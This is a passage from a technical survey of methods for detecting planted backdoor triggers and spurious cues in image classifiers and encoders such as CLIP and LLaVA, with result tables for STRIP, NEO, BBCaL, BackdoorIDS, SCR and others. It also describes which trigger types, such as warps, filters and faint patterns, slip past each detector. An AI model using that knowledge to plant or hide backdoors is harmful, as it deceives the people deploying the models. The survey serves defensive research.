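where g′ is the slope of the loss and is never negative. If γ is consistently smaller than δ, the bound is negative and training shrinks the weights. With δ = 0.3, for example, a group with strength 0.1 loses weight, while one with strength 0.8 may keep or gain it. Sikka and colleagues conclude that training concentrates a robust trigger in a few strong features.

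The proof doesn't assume that the features belong to a trigger. The same bound applies to ordinary features in any network trained to withstand small disturbances, so only the experiments support the claim that accuracy falls faster in backdoored networks.

Sikka and colleagues tested the method on 810 digit classifiers and on about 1,000 models from each of the first three TrojAI rounds. Roughly half of the models were backdoored. They trained the second network on 80% of the models and tested it on 10%. The table gives the AUC for their method and two others. Cassandra detects backdoors by examining how a model responds to universal perturbations.

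| Method | Digits | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual attributions | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Cassandra | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Neural Cleanse | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.61 |

The clear gain over Cassandra is in round 2, which introduced filter triggers, more network designs and backdoors with only one or two source classes. The published version, *Detecting Trojaned DNNs using counterfactual attributions* (Roy, Jha and colleagues, 2023), reports beating adversarial-attack methods by 5.8 percentage points and trigger reconstruction by 23.5% on four TrojAI benchmarks. But K-Arm, which also reconstructs triggers, had AUCs of at least 0.90 on the official test models, so the attribution method doesn't beat the best patch searches.

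In round 2, a slightly weaker version of the method had an AUC of 0.83 for polygon triggers and 0.65 for filters. The AUC was 0.95 for backdoors that worked on every source class, 0.63 for those with two source classes and 0.55, close to guessing, for those with one. Sikka and colleagues suggest that the ghost neurons are harder to find from clean pictures when the attacker has poisoned fewer classes. The AUC was also higher when at least 29% of the training data was poisoned (0.78) than when less was (0.62).

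### Explanations that form a cluster

A defender who has the training data can compare explanations across thousands of inputs. If a backdoor always relies on the same features, explanations of triggered inputs should be similar. *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* (Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to a network that labels records of computer traffic as benign or malicious.

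Høyheim and colleagues use a network of ReLU neurons, which output zero whenever their input is negative. For any one record, the neurons that output zero add nothing to the score, and the remaining connections from the inputs to the output are the active paths. With those paths fixed, the score before the last step is exactly linear in the inputs, so feature j contributes βⱼ·xⱼ, where xⱼ is its value and βⱼ is the gradient of the score with respect to xⱼ. The researchers calculate these contributions for every record that the network labels benign and group similar records with a clustering algorithm. They then look for the features whose average contribution in a cluster differs most from their average contribution in the largest cluster. An analyst inspects those features.

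In the first test, the trigger was an unusual value in one of 121 features, the highest "time to live" of the packets in a record. This counter limits how many times machines can pass a packet on. It ranged from 62 to 64 in ordinary records and was 66 in triggered ones, which made up 1% of the data. The method put 3,233 triggered records in a cluster of their own and left three in the main one. When the trigger used two features, 430 of 3,573 triggered records ended up in the main cluster, but both features still stood out.

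Høyheim and colleagues then removed the weights that connected the suspicious features to paths common in the triggered cluster. This repair raised the share of malicious records that the network classified as malicious from 5.19% to 90.91% with the one-feature trigger, and from 0% to 90.48% with the two-feature trigger. Both new rates were about the same as for malicious records without a trigger. The repair did not require retraining the network.

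This is a small test on one synthetic dataset, with backdoors that the researchers planted and no comparison with other methods. Both triggers used values that never occurred in clean data, which should make clustering easier. The method also needs data that contain triggered records. It can't distinguish a backdoor from a strong correlation that the network learned from untampered data, so an analyst has to know that a traffic classifier shouldn't depend on a time-to-live value.

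### When the explanation itself is misleading

Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger showed in *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) that a backdoored network can produce misleading explanations along with its wrong labels, so an explanation that shows nothing suspicious does not prove that the image has no trigger.

A change of label is harder to dispute than an attribution map. If adding a region from one picture to other pictures makes the classifier assign most of them to the same class, the region has that effect whatever a map shows. SentiNet and MISA both check for such changes, but only with regions or features that attributions select, so a misleading map could still cause them to miss the trigger. Searches such as Neural Cleanse and K-Arm avoid this weakness because they don't use a map.

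Maps are also more trustworthy if the defender knows that nobody tampered with the network, because an attacker who controls only a patch in the picture has much less influence over the maps. Chou and colleagues found that as they made an adversarial patch less visible to Grad-CAM, it also fooled the classifier less often.

*Revealing Vulnerabilities of Neural Networks in Parameter Learning* (Kadir, Addluri and Sonntag, 2024) describes a repair for networks of unknown origin that needs no retraining. Many image networks rescale their internal features using numbers learned during training, and Kadir and colleagues found that these numbers can carry part of the manipulation. Their repair discards the learned numbers and rescales each channel of features to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, calculated from the pictures being classified. Across three kinds of attack on explanations, this cut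 the attack success rate by about 99% and reduced the mean squared difference between the network's explanation maps and those of an untampered network by 91%. The tests covered only small colour pictures and traffic signs, and the defender needs access to the network's internal layers.

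## Can people find an unknown trigger by studying explanations?

Someone who already suspects that a yellow Post-it is the trigger can test this without an explanation, by adding one to clean pictures. Finding an unknown trigger is harder because the person doesn't know what to look for. People who studied heat maps mostly failed at this. They did better with pictures generated to activate a backdoor, but in those tests the triggers were easy to recognise and the tools were given the correct target class.

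Some of the evidence concerns false cues rather than planted triggers. A false cue is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is unrelated to the task, such as a hospital's tag on an X-ray. Networks often learn such cues by accident. Adding the cue to a picture can then change the network's prediction, as a trigger would, so experiments can use false cues in place of triggers.

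### Heat maps, concepts and training examples

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained networks to rely on a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background. They added the cue to the training pictures of one class and left the labels correct, much like a clean-label backdoor attack. The networks estimated bone age from hand X-rays, graded arthritis from knee X-rays or identified dog breeds. The researchers counted a network as relying on a cue if adding it changed the prediction to the cue's class for more than 85% of pictures from other classes, and as clean if every cue did so for fewer than 10%.

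The researchers tested three types of explanation. Four attribution methods, including integrated gradients, produced heat maps. TCAV measured how strongly a class's score depends on a concept that the user illustrates with example pictures. Influence functions ranked the training pictures by how much each one affects the network's error on a given picture.

Adebayo and colleagues compared heat maps using a similarity score that is close to 0 for unrelated images and 1 for identical ones. The table gives the range of scores across the four attribution methods for the tag on hand X-rays.

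| Maps compared | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Network that uses the tag, on pictures with the tag, against an ideal map of the tag | 0.65–0.81 |
| Network that uses the tag against a clean network, on pictures without the tag | 0.35–0.75 |
| Clean network, on pictures with the tag, against an ideal map of the tag | 0.46–0.61 |

The maps highlighted the tag when the network used it, but they also partly highlighted it when the network ignored it. With the blurred background, similarity to the ideal map was only 0.13 to 0.21, even for a network that relied on the blur.

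The middle row represents someone who has no picture containing the cue. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert this person. But by their own rule of thumb, scores between 0.2 and 0.4 mean weak similarity, and three of the four methods scored below 0.4, so the two networks' maps did differ. A user would have difficulty noticing this because they normally see only the suspect network's maps and don't know what a clean network's would look like.

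TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them by name. The scores for ordinary concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, did not indicate a problem. Using segments of the pictures as concepts avoids having to guess the cue, but this isolated the tag in only 25% of examples and did not work for the stripes or the blur. Influence functions needed a picture that already contained the cue.

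Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. They told only one of the two groups about possible false cues. The table shows the median answers on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

| Shown to participants | Clean model, not told | Clean model, told | False cue, not told | False cue, told |
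|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Without a warning, explanations lowered the flawed model's median from 4 to 3, which suggests some doubt but not rejection. Only people who had both the warning and the TCAV scores tended to reject it.

### Information that people can't see

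Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, reached a more favourable answer by replacing the person with a trained classifier. For each cue, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that didn't. They generated explanations from 70 networks of each kind and trained the classifier to tell which kind an explanation came from. The score is the classifier's accuracy on explanations from the remaining 60 networks, where guessing would average 50%.

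The score has a basis in information theory. If half the explanations come from each kind of network, the lowest possible cross-entropy loss, in bits, is

1 − D,

where D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of explanations. D is 0 if the two sets have the same distribution and 1 if they never overlap. In practice, the classifiers rarely came close to this minimum, so Cardozo and colleagues report accuracy instead.

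The experiments used two datasets of simple computer-drawn shapes and three cues: a small square, a stripe, and noise over the whole image. The table shows the range of accuracy across the cues.

| Explanation | dSprites | 3dshapes |
|---|---|---|
| Heat maps (integrated gradients) | 72–83% | 99–100% |
| Influential training pictures | 80–89% | 68–87% |
| Extracted concepts | 71–74% | 57–72% |

On 3dshapes, heat maps revealed that the network relied on the cue at least 98% of the time, even for pictures that didn't contain the cue or belong to its class. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in those maps that a person could use.

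This is compatible with the human study, because the classifier had an advantage that the participants lacked. Although nobody described the false cue to it, it learned from 70 networks with that cue and 70 without it, and then judged new networks with the same cue. The experiment therefore shows that explanations contain information about a false cue, but not that anyone could use it to find an unfamiliar kind of cue. A defender who can train many example models could use this information, as Hu and colleagues and Sikka and colleagues do when they train a second network to recognise backdoored models.

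Cardozo and colleagues also criticise the earlier similarity scores for lacking a baseline. In a test with artificial explanations, heat maps of pure noise scored 0.965 on the measure for known cues, and ideal maps scored 1.000. Their own classifier performed no better than chance on the noise maps.

### Recognising a generated trigger

Heat maps can only highlight what is already in a picture, so a defender needs a triggered picture to find the trigger with them. Without one, the defender can generate images that push the network towards a class and look for a recognisable object in them. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this helps people find planted triggers.

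They put 12 backdoors into one ImageNet classifier. Four used patches, such as a smiley emoji. Four used styles, such as redrawing the whole picture in a jellybean texture. The other four used natural features, such as a fork, whose presence in a photograph could make the network label it "cicada". The patches worked at least 92% of the time and the styles at least 82%, but the natural features worked only 31% to 43% of the time.

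The researchers compared nine ways of generating images. Some maximise the activity of a neuron, and others optimise a patch that changes the labels the network gives to other pictures. A third approach adjusts the input to an image generator until it produces a patch with this effect, and these patches usually look more like objects. SNAFUE, one of the new methods, then searches for real photographs whose effect on the network's internal features is similar to that of these patches.

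For each backdoor, 100 people per method saw ten generated images and chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time. No method averaged more than 50% correct. The generator-based methods and SNAFUE were among the best, and TABOR, an extension of Neural Cleanse, was among the worst. None of the methods worked for the style triggers. Showing people the images from all nine methods gave the best average, though not by a statistically significant margin.

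Choosing from eight options is easier than naming a trigger unaided. The tools were also given the target class and, where it mattered, the source class. Heat maps had even more help, because Casper and colleagues gave 16 attribution methods pictures that already contained a patch trigger, but most still struggled to highlight it better than a simple edge detector.

A competition based on this benchmark came closer to real discovery. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) asked entrants to beat the previous best success rate of 49% on the 12 backdoors and to name four secret triggers by any means. Yun and co-workers set a new record on the multiple-choice test with an improved image generator.

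The secret triggers were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. Two of the five entries identified all four, two identified three, and one, which used SNAFUE, identified only the spoon. Four entries identified the chair, although it activated its backdoor only 17.6% of the time. The entrants knew the target classes and knew that the triggers were natural features, so they had much less to search than someone examining an unfamiliar model.

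Both entries that named all four triggers compared the suspect network with a clean one. One of them, TextCAVs, needs no example pictures. It uses CLIP to turn a word into a direction in the network's internal features, and measures how much moving in that direction raises the class's score. It lists the words that affect the suspect network much more than they affect an ordinary ImageNet network. This comparison removes words that are just typical of the class, but a defender with a custom-built classifier may have no clean network to compare it with.

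Without such a comparison, real features can hide the trigger. One entry that only maximised similarity to the target class often produced images of the class's ordinary features. Other entries penalised patches that looked like the target class. Style triggers remained difficult for every method.

### Putting two pictures side by side

A person can make a more specific comparison by looking at a picture beside a realistic-looking counterfactual. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) gives an example from a network that judges whether people are smiling. Each photograph has a watermark, which is usually darker on the smiling faces. One counterfactual turns up the corners of a person's mouth, while another darkens the watermark and leaves the mouth unchanged.

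Delzer and Bender call the altered mouth a "true" counterfactual, because the person is actually smiling, and the darker watermark a "false" one. The false one is more useful for finding a trigger because it reveals what the network wrongly relies on.

Viewers learn little from a counterfactual that changes too much, such as a completely different photograph of a smiling person. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) warn in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* that the smallest change can be misleading too. If a face is already on the border between "smiling" and "serious", a faint mixture of unrelated pixels can flip the label. The researchers prefer to change one recognisable feature clearly, even if the total change is larger.

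Smooth Counterfactual Explorer (SCE) is designed to find counterfactuals that follow the network's main behaviour, change few features, and differ enough from one another to reveal several reasons for a decision. It trains a second network to imitate the suspect one with smoother gradients. It then passes the gradients through a diffusion model, as DISTIL does in its search for triggers, and restores the original pixels wherever a change isn't needed. After finding one counterfactual, SCE blocks that change so that the next search must find a different one.

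Bender and colleagues estimated how many label changes were adversarial noise by checking whether each one also worked on a separately trained imitation of the network. With a watermark as the false cue, 100% of SCE's successful changes also worked on the imitation, compared with 12% to 56% for three earlier methods. SCE's rate fell to 64% on a network with a different design. Realistic-looking output can therefore still be adversarial.

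### Asking about the class instead of the cue

A person can use these pairs without guessing the cue. In *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) ask a "teacher" only whether the real feature of the class has changed, for instance whether the person in the picture is now smiling. If it hasn't, they add the altered picture to the training data with its original label and retrain the network. This applies Freiesleben's misclassification criterion, since the teacher identifies altered pictures that the network labels wrongly.

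In one experiment, a person taught a network that should have judged the brightness of a small square but relied on the background's brightness instead. The person's answers improved the network, while random answers reduced its accuracy to chance. In most of the other experiments, the teacher was a network trained on data without the false cue. With that teacher, average accuracy across the combinations of class and cue rose from 51.1% to 94.5% on the squares and from 51.3% to 79.6% on the smiling faces. The quality of the counterfactuals mattered a great deal. When ACE, an older method, replaced SCE, accuracy on the squares did not improve.

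Delzer and Bender later compared this approach with four other repair methods, using small data sets in which the cue nearly always matched the label. This approach improved accuracy most consistently. The other four methods require identifying which pictures contain the cue, so Delzer and Bender used SpRAy, which groups similar heat maps, much as Høyheim and colleagues group explanations of network traffic. SpRAy worked poorly with complex cues and with data in which very few pictures had a cue that did not match the label. In most of the data sets, each of the rarest combinations of class and cue had only eight training pictures and two validation pictures.

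### Where a false cue differs from a planted trigger

A defender looking for a planted trigger often has no pictures that contain it, so SpRAy would have no group of triggered pictures to find. Like other searches restricted to realistic pictures, SCE may never reach a trigger that is absent from the defender's pictures, and its imitation network may not learn the backdoor. The smiling experiment was easier in both respects because every photograph had a watermark.

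An attacker can also choose a trigger that means nothing to a person, such as faint noise. Casper and colleagues chose triggers that people could see and name, so their success rates don't apply to triggers that people can't recognize. The benchmark paper also notes that networks tend to learn the link between a trigger and its label especially strongly, so planted triggers may be much easier to find than ordinary flaws.

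## What does disturbing a suspicious input reveal?

A strong trigger can keep a picture in the target class even when the rest of the picture changes a lot. In the invented backdoored model from earlier, the triggered input (0.1, 0.3, 1) stays in the target class even if x₁ and x₂ both fall to zero, because the trigger x₃ is enough on its own.

A defender can disturb a suspicious picture and check whether the network's label survives unusually large changes or depends on a single small part of the picture. Many of these checks need only the network's outputs. They all have trouble with fragile triggers, because the disturbance destroys the trigger along with the rest of the picture.

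### Blending in other pictures

STRIP, which Gao and co-workers published in 2019, blends the suspicious picture with clean pictures from other classes, one at a time. As Xue, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Backdoor in Deep Neural Networks via Intentional Adversarial Perturbations*, explain, the network classifies every blend, and STRIP measures how uncertain the predictions are. For a prediction with class probabilities pᵢ, the entropy in bits is

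H = −Σ pᵢ·log₂ pᵢ.

It is 0 when one class has all the probability and highest when the classes are equally likely. STRIP averages the entropy over the blends. A low average suggests a trigger, because the network remains sure of its answer whatever the other picture shows. (Xue and colleagues state the rule the wrong way round in a later passage.)

Suppose a network has four classes and the defender makes two blends of each picture.

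| Picture | First blend | Second blend | Average entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign with Post-it | 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 (0.24 bits) | 0.94, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 (0.42 bits) | 0.33 bits |
| Plain stop sign | 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 (1.85 bits) | 0.50, 0.30, 0.10, 0.10 (1.69 bits) | 1.77 bits |

A cut-off of 1 bit would flag only the sign with the Post-it. In practice, two blends are too few. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) tested STRIP with 100 blends per picture, each mixing the picture in equal parts with a different clean one. This took 3 milliseconds per picture on a fast graphics processor.

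Blending also weakens the trigger. An opaque Post-it usually survives at half strength, but a faint pattern may not, in which case STRIP misclassifies the triggered picture as clean. In *Model Agnostic Defence against Backdoor Attacks in Machine Learning*, Udeshi, Peng and colleagues (2019) point out that STRIP is also weak against backdoors that work on only one source class. These backdoors need the features of that class as well as the trigger, and mixing in other classes hides those features.

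### Covering part of the picture

Udeshi and colleagues' own method, NEO, covers one small square of the picture at a time until the label changes. It fills the square with the picture's dominant colour, which the trigger is unlikely to share. If the colours matched, as with a yellow square over a yellow Post-it trigger, the backdoor could stay active.

A changed label could also mean that NEO has covered an important part of the real object. NEO therefore pastes what it covered onto clean pictures and reports a backdoor only if most of their labels change. SentiNet does a similar check, but it needs the network's gradients to choose the region, while NEO needs only predicted labels. NEO also uses the network's label for the covered picture as the corrected answer.

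Udeshi and colleagues used more than 3,000 pictures to test NEO on three backdoored networks. It detected and corrected about 88% of the triggered pictures on average. In the best cases it raised no false alarms and took 4.4 milliseconds per picture. It relies on a small square covering the whole trigger, so it can't handle triggers made of scattered pixels, a warp or a colour filter.

### Adding a universal perturbation

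Xue and colleagues disturb the input much more gently than STRIP does, to avoid destroying faint triggers. They use 300 clean pictures to compute a universal perturbation η for the suspect network, keeping the largest change to any pixel as small as possible. For each suspicious picture x, they compare the labels F(x) and F(x + η). The perturbation should change the label of a clean picture, so if the label stays the same, they conclude that the picture carries a trigger.

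They compared this test with STRIP on faint patch triggers.

| Pictures | Triggered, STRIP flags | Triggered, new test flags | Clean, STRIP flags | Clean, new test flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | 63.4% | 99.6% | 32.6% | 9.3% |
| Small colour pictures | 96.3% | 99.8% | 10.4% | 10.2% |
| Traffic signs | 74.0% | 99.9% | 11.2% | 1.2% |

The direction of the perturbation matters as much as its size. When Xue and colleagues fitted a separate perturbation to each picture, the detection rate fell to as little as 65.2%. The smallest change that gives a triggered picture a different label is one that disables the trigger, so a perturbation fitted to that picture disables it, whereas one computed from clean pictures mostly leaves it intact.

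The false alarms may come from clean pictures that belong to the backdoor's target class. Mu and colleagues found that adversarial attacks on a backdoored network tend to push pictures towards that class. If η does the same, clean pictures already in the class will keep their labels. In a data set with ten equal classes, that would be about 10% of clean pictures, close to the false-alarm rates for clothing and small colour pictures. Xue and colleagues don't report which classes the false alarms came from.

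They also treat a single flagged picture as a sign that the network has a backdoor. At a false positive rate of 10%, testing 20 clean pictures would lead them to judge a network backdoored about 88% of the time. Their tests covered squares, crosses and bars, some of them 80% transparent, but no warps or input-specific patterns.

### Brighter pixels and growing noise

SCALE-UP, published in 2023, multiplies an image's pixel values and checks how often the label stays the same. Hu, Guan and colleagues (2024) tested it in *BBCaL* with factors of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. A patch trigger tends to survive this scaling, but a second picture blended over the whole image tends to lose its detail, so SCALE-UP often misses it.

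A warp or an input-specific pattern can be even more fragile. If the pattern fits only one exact picture, a little noise can break the match and change the label sooner than it would for a clean picture. A test that flags only unusually stable labels will miss such a trigger. BBCaL, the new method, treats both unusually stable and unusually unstable labels as suspicious.

It makes seven copies of the picture, with noise that starts at zero and grows in steps of 0.2, and finds how far along the series the first label lasts. Suppose the label of a warped stop sign lasts for one copy, that of a plain sign for four, and that of a sign with a Post-it for all seven. BBCaL flags the warped sign and the one with the Post-it. (The paper gives the clean range as 1 to 6, which would let the warped sign through, so the lower limit is presumably meant to be exclusive.)

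The table gives AUCs for small colour pictures. STRIP also needs the network's probabilities, while SCALE-UP and BBCaL need only its labels.

| Trigger | STRIP | SCALE-UP | BBCaL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Blended picture | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.90 |
| Faint wave pattern | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| Warp | 0.46 | 0.78 | 0.95 |
| Input-specific pattern | 0.49 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Colour filter | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.80 |

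BBCaL is slightly less accurate on patches but does much better on fragile triggers. The best disturbance depended on the trigger. When Hu and colleagues mixed in other pictures instead of adding noise, the AUC rose to 0.98 for the patch and 0.99 for the blended picture, but fell to 0.80 for the warp.

Image filters used as triggers remain hard to detect because the predicted label responds to noise much as a clean picture's does. It stays the same through the first noisy copies but changes before the last. BBCaL's AUC, averaged over nine attacks, was 0.91 on small colour pictures and 0.84 on both traffic signs and larger photographs. About a fifth of the small colour pictures it flagged were clean, and that share would be much higher if triggers were rare.

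Hu and colleagues also use a simplified model of a network to derive how much noise it should take to change a clean picture's label. As printed, the formula gives a negative amount for any correctly classified picture, so the support for BBCaL comes from the experiments.

### Masking a picture until its embedding jumps

Many image systems now start from a ready-made encoder, a network that turns a picture into a list of numbers called an embedding. Other networks use the embedding to classify or describe the picture, so a backdoor in the encoder affects all of them. The person checking the encoder may have neither class labels nor clean data. *BackdoorIDS* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test that needs only the encoder and the suspicious picture.

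BackdoorIDS divides the picture into 256 squares and masks them one by one in random order until three quarters are masked. The embedding of a clean picture should drift gradually. When a trigger is present, the rest of the picture barely affects the embedding, so the embedding hardly moves at first. Once the masking disables the trigger, the encoder responds to the ordinary content again and the embedding jumps.

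To find the jump, BackdoorIDS multiplies the average distance between the first five embeddings by a constant s. It uses the result as the radius for DBSCAN, an algorithm that puts points in the same cluster if a chain of close neighbours connects them, and flags the picture as triggered if there is more than one cluster. For example, if s is 5 and a triggered picture's first embeddings are 0.002 apart on average, the radius is 0.01, so a later jump of 0.04 splits the series. A clean picture whose first embeddings average 0.01 apart gets a radius of 0.05, so its series stays in one cluster even with a step of 0.04.

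The table shows results when 5% of the pictures carried a trigger. Accuracy counts every flagged picture as an error. LLaVA-1.5 describes pictures in words, so its last column gives a score for caption quality.

| Encoder | Trigger | Triggered pictures flagged | Clean pictures flagged | Clean accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | White square | 95.8% | 17.4% | 79.1%, 65.7% |
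| ResNet-34 | White square | 82.8% | 19.2% | 75.0%, 56.0% |
| CLIP (ResNet-50) | Optimised patch | 93.1% | 28.4% | 57.5%, 42.5% |
| CLIP (vision transformer) | Optimised patch | 95.8% | 25.8% | 61.4%, 46.9% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Pattern over whole picture | 97.0% | 23.8% | 85.3, 68.7 |

BackdoorIDS has high detection rates for a method that uses no clean data. Its lowest rate, on ResNet-34, understates its performance, because just over half of the triggered pictures it missed failed to activate the backdoor anyway. False alarms are a bigger problem. On ResNet-18, BackdoorIDS flagged about 1,250 triggered pictures and 4,300 clean ones, so more than three quarters of its alarms were false.

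Using 64 larger squares instead of 256 cut the false positive rate on the CLIP vision transformer from 25.8% to 6.7%, but it lowered detection from 95.8% to 86.4%. The constant s also has to be set for each kind of encoder. Huang and colleagues used 5 for the two ResNets and 50 for CLIP and LLaVA-1.5. The check took 0.03 seconds per picture on the smallest encoder and 3.2 seconds on LLaVA-1.5, which takes almost ten seconds to answer.

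The method failed on the CLIP vision transformer under heavy JPEG compression. Huang and colleagues did not test warps. A trigger that stopped working after the first few squares would increase the starting distance and therefore the radius, which could hide the jump.

### Rebuilding a picture's features from clean ones

Clean pictures of the same class can vary widely, and a detector can mistake this variation for tampering. A defender who has the training data and a few trusted pictures can allow for it. *SCR* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) does this without disturbing the picture. For each training picture, it calculates what the internal features would look like if they came only from clean pictures with the same label.

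They first train a network on the suspect data. For a picture with features h, they choose weights aⱼ that minimise

‖h − Σ aⱼhⱼ‖² + λ‖a‖²,

where the hⱼ are the features of 30 clean reference pictures from the labelled class. The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. The weighted average Σ aⱼhⱼ serves as a clean counterpart of the picture, and the residual r = h − Σ aⱼhⱼ is whatever the clean pictures can't explain.

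A large residual may only mean that the picture is unusual. SCR therefore looks for many residuals in one class that point the same way, as they should if the pictures share a trigger. It models each class's residuals as a mixture of two groups, one centred on zero and the other on a shift u. A class is suspicious if its u is much longer than the other classes'. Within that class, SCR flags pictures whose residuals extend unusually far in the direction of u, compared with the clean references' own residuals.

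Yang and colleagues tested SCR against twelve attacks, including warps, clean-label attacks and input-specific patterns, and it found at least 98% of the poisoned pictures every time. The average false positive rate was 1.96% on CIFAR-10, 0.43% on CIFAR-100 (similar pictures in 100 classes) and 0.23% on Tiny ImageNet (200 classes). SCR removed nothing from training sets without poisoned pictures.

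Both the comparison between classes and the shared direction are essential. Without the comparison, SCR flagged 47% to 63% of clean pictures. When Yang and colleagues used the length of the residual instead of its direction, detection on CIFAR-100 fell from 99.9% to 16.0%.

Despite its low false positive rates, SCR can remove many clean pictures from one class, because it removes pictures only from classes it flags as suspicious. If all the false alarms fell in the target class, SCR removed about a fifth of that class's clean pictures on CIFAR-10 and more than 40% on the other two data sets. After retraining, the average attack success rate was below 1%, but accuracy on the target class was two to four percentage points lower than after removing exactly the poisoned pictures.

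SCR assumes that the attacker has a single target class, so, like SODA, it could miss a backdoor in every class. It also can't help someone who has only a finished network and one suspicious picture.

### Disturbing the network instead of the picture

Keenan and colleagues change the network's weights instead of the picture, as BAN does when it checks a whole model. They test whether these changes affect the network's response to the suspicious picture in the same way as its response to trusted pictures. If the network relies on the same features for two pictures, such as a detector for aeroplane wings, damaging those features should affect its response to both. Its response to a triggered picture depends on whatever recognises the trigger, so that response should change differently.

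Functional attribution takes about 2,000 small random steps around the trained weights. Each step also follows the gradient on a set of clean pictures and pulls the weights back towards their original values. After every step, Keenan and colleagues record each picture's loss, which is high when the network gives a low probability to the label it originally chose. They then correlate the suspicious picture's losses with those of the trusted pictures.

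Suppose a trusted picture has losses of 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4 after each of four steps. A picture with losses of 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.6 has a correlation of 0.99 with it, while one with losses of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4 has a correlation of 0. One version of the score averages these correlations within each class and takes the highest average, since a clean picture should resemble at least one class. Another version also penalises differences in the size of the losses. The loss of a triggered picture often rises more sharply, perhaps because the backdoor is more sensitive to changed weights than ordinary features. Changing the network can therefore disturb a label that survives changes to the picture.

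In theory, triggered pictures should behave differently from clean ones, because a backdoor must not harm accuracy on clean pictures and so should rely mainly on directions in weight space that hardly affect them. Keenan and colleagues checked this on a digit classifier with about 12,500 weights. The 208 directions that mattered most to clean pictures contained 90% of the squared length of the clean gradients, while it took 1,605 directions to reach the same share for triggered pictures. By their formula, detection should work if a certain ratio exceeds 1. The ratio here was 1.15, which is a narrow margin, and they have not repeated the measurements on a large network.

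They compared the method with STRIP and TeCo. TeCo applies different corruptions to a picture at increasing strength, and looks for a label that withstands some kinds much better than others. The tests covered seven attacks on CIFAR-10 and six on each of three other data sets, with 5% of the training pictures poisoned. The measure is

(fall in attack success rate − fall in clean accuracy + 1) / 2,

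which is 0.5 for a defence that does nothing and 1 for a perfect one. The table shows averages for the version of functional attribution that penalises differences in size, and for one that examines all the test pictures together.

| Data set | STRIP | TeCo | Functional attribution, one picture at a time | Functional attribution, all together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
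| CIFAR-100 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| German traffic signs | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

On the CIFAR-10 network with a warping trigger, STRIP and TeCo both scored 0.50, no better than guessing, while functional attribution scored 0.91. Examining many images together helps because triggered images also react similarly to one another and form a group, but a system that must act immediately, such as a car that may need to brake, can't wait for a large batch.

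These scores are somewhat optimistic for all three detectors, because Keenan and colleagues chose the cut-off that gave each its best result. A defender without triggered examples would have to choose the cut-off using only clean pictures. The choice of score also matters. Against a trigger that reduces the number of colours, the two versions based on plain correlation scored 0.50 on Tiny ImageNet, compared with 0.77 for the version in the table. When only 0.1% of the training pictures were poisoned, the best version for single pictures averaged 0.63, barely ahead of the best rival's 0.59.

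Functional attribution needs the classifier's weights and more computation than STRIP or TeCo. It took 120 milliseconds per picture, compared with 64 for TeCo, though using 250 steps instead of 2,000 would cut its time to about 15 milliseconds with little loss of accuracy. The main CIFAR-10 tests used 2,500 trusted pictures for comparison and another 2,500 to guide the steps. On one blended attack, using only 50 comparison pictures still gave an AUC of 0.988. The trusted pictures must be clean, because the AUC on that attack fell from 0.997 to 0.878 when 5% of them contained the same trigger.

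## Do these signals catch adversarial inputs to clean classifiers?

These signals catch many of the inputs that standard attacks produce, but attackers who design their attack around the detector have often evaded it. A clean classifier has no planted trigger, so there is no single pattern to find. The attacker usually computes a new perturbation for each image, whereas someone using a backdoor adds the same trigger every time. Sikka and colleagues point out that a practical trigger must also keep working when it is changed slightly. An attacker looking for the smallest possible perturbation doesn't need it to survive such changes and usually stops just past the decision boundary, where a second small change may restore the original label.

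In the invented clean linear model from earlier, where g = x₁ + x₂ − 1.5, the clean positive input (0.9, 0.9) leaves the target class after a total change of 0.3. If an attacker raises x₁ in the input (0.4, 0.5) until g is 0.02, a change of just over 0.02 undoes the attack. In the invented backdoored model, the triggered input (0.1, 0.3, 1) needs a change of 0.78 to leave the target class. STRIP looks for unusually stable labels, so it would tend to miss the adversarial input. A detector for such inputs has to look for unusually unstable labels instead.

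Adversarial patches are an exception because attackers design them to work on many pictures, so they behave more like triggers. SentiNet caught nearly all of them on a clean network by pasting them onto other pictures.

### How much effort does it take to flip the label again?

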